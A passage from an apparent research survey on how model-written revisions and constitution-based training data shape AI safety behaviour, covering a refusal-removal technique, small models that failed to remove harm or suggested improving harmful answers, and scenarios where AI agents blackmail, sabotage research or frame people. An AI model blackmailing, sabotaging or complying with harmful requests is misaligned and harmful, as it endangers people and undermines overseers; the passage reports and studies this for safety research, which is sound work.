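The finished model often ended its answers by repeating pleasantries. Zhang traced this to revised answers that ended in strings of repeated emojis, which apparently taught the model to repeat itself. Zhang suggests that refusing toxic questions made the model less helpful. But MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary requests, and most of the drop in score came in the second turn, so the repetition may be a better explanation. Retraining on revised answers without the repeated emojis would test this. A person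 checking the data would probably have noticed them.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested the revision step alone on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first disabled the models' refusals by removing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and revised them.

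The two models based on Llama 3.1 removed much of the harm from the answers they revised. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some of their critiques included suggestions for improving the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 itself sometimes added a warning but left the dangerous content in place. Training on such revisions without checking them would teach the student model to comply with harmful requests.

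The difference between model families may come partly from the procedure that disabled refusals. It lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, while the Llama models lost less than a percentage point. The results therefore don't show how well an unmodified Qwen model would revise its answers.

### Which training text carries over

Safety training also has to work in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These scenarios test the model's own conduct rather than its responses to harmful requests from users, but the training data came from methods much like those above.

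The researchers first had Claude write and respond to thousands of similar dilemmas, and kept only the responses in which it behaved well. For another version, they gave Claude instructions about ethics and honesty as it responded, then removed the instructions before training, as in context distillation. The responses written with these instructions included more reasoning about values.

They also made a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted each answer with similar instructions and then rewrote it using the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the test scenarios after training on each dataset.

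| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with added instructions | about 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users, with the constitutional rewrite | 3 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users, without the rewrite | – | 19 |

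The responses in the second and third rows of data show the same good behaviour, but those with more ethical reasoning worked much better. The advice data matched the best of the other datasets with about 1/28 as much text, even though it resembled the test much less. It also gave the best overall result in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5.

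The last two rows come closest to a controlled test of model revision. Leaving out the final rewrite raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, so most of the benefit came from revising the drafts. However, the rewrite could have changed the answers' length and detail as well as their ethics, and a model wrote both versions. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

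Training on text other than demonstrations also helped. In another experiment, model-written documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught facts about the constitution better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. All the experiments used Anthropic's models, so results may differ for other models.

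### A comparison on the same harmful prompts

A direct comparison of human and model authors would need little data, since 500 to 1,000 safe answers were enough to change LLaMA 7B's behaviour. Researchers could give trained writers and a model the same policy and the same 1,000 prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model could then revise its own answers to make a third dataset, and the writers could edit the model's answers to make a fourth. Researchers would need to test the model trained on each dataset for both harmful compliance and needless refusal, and have people judge its tone.

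With existing prompts, the writers would not have to invent harmful requests. They would still have to read them, but researchers could leave out the most disturbing categories, and only the editors would need to see any harmful answers the model produced.
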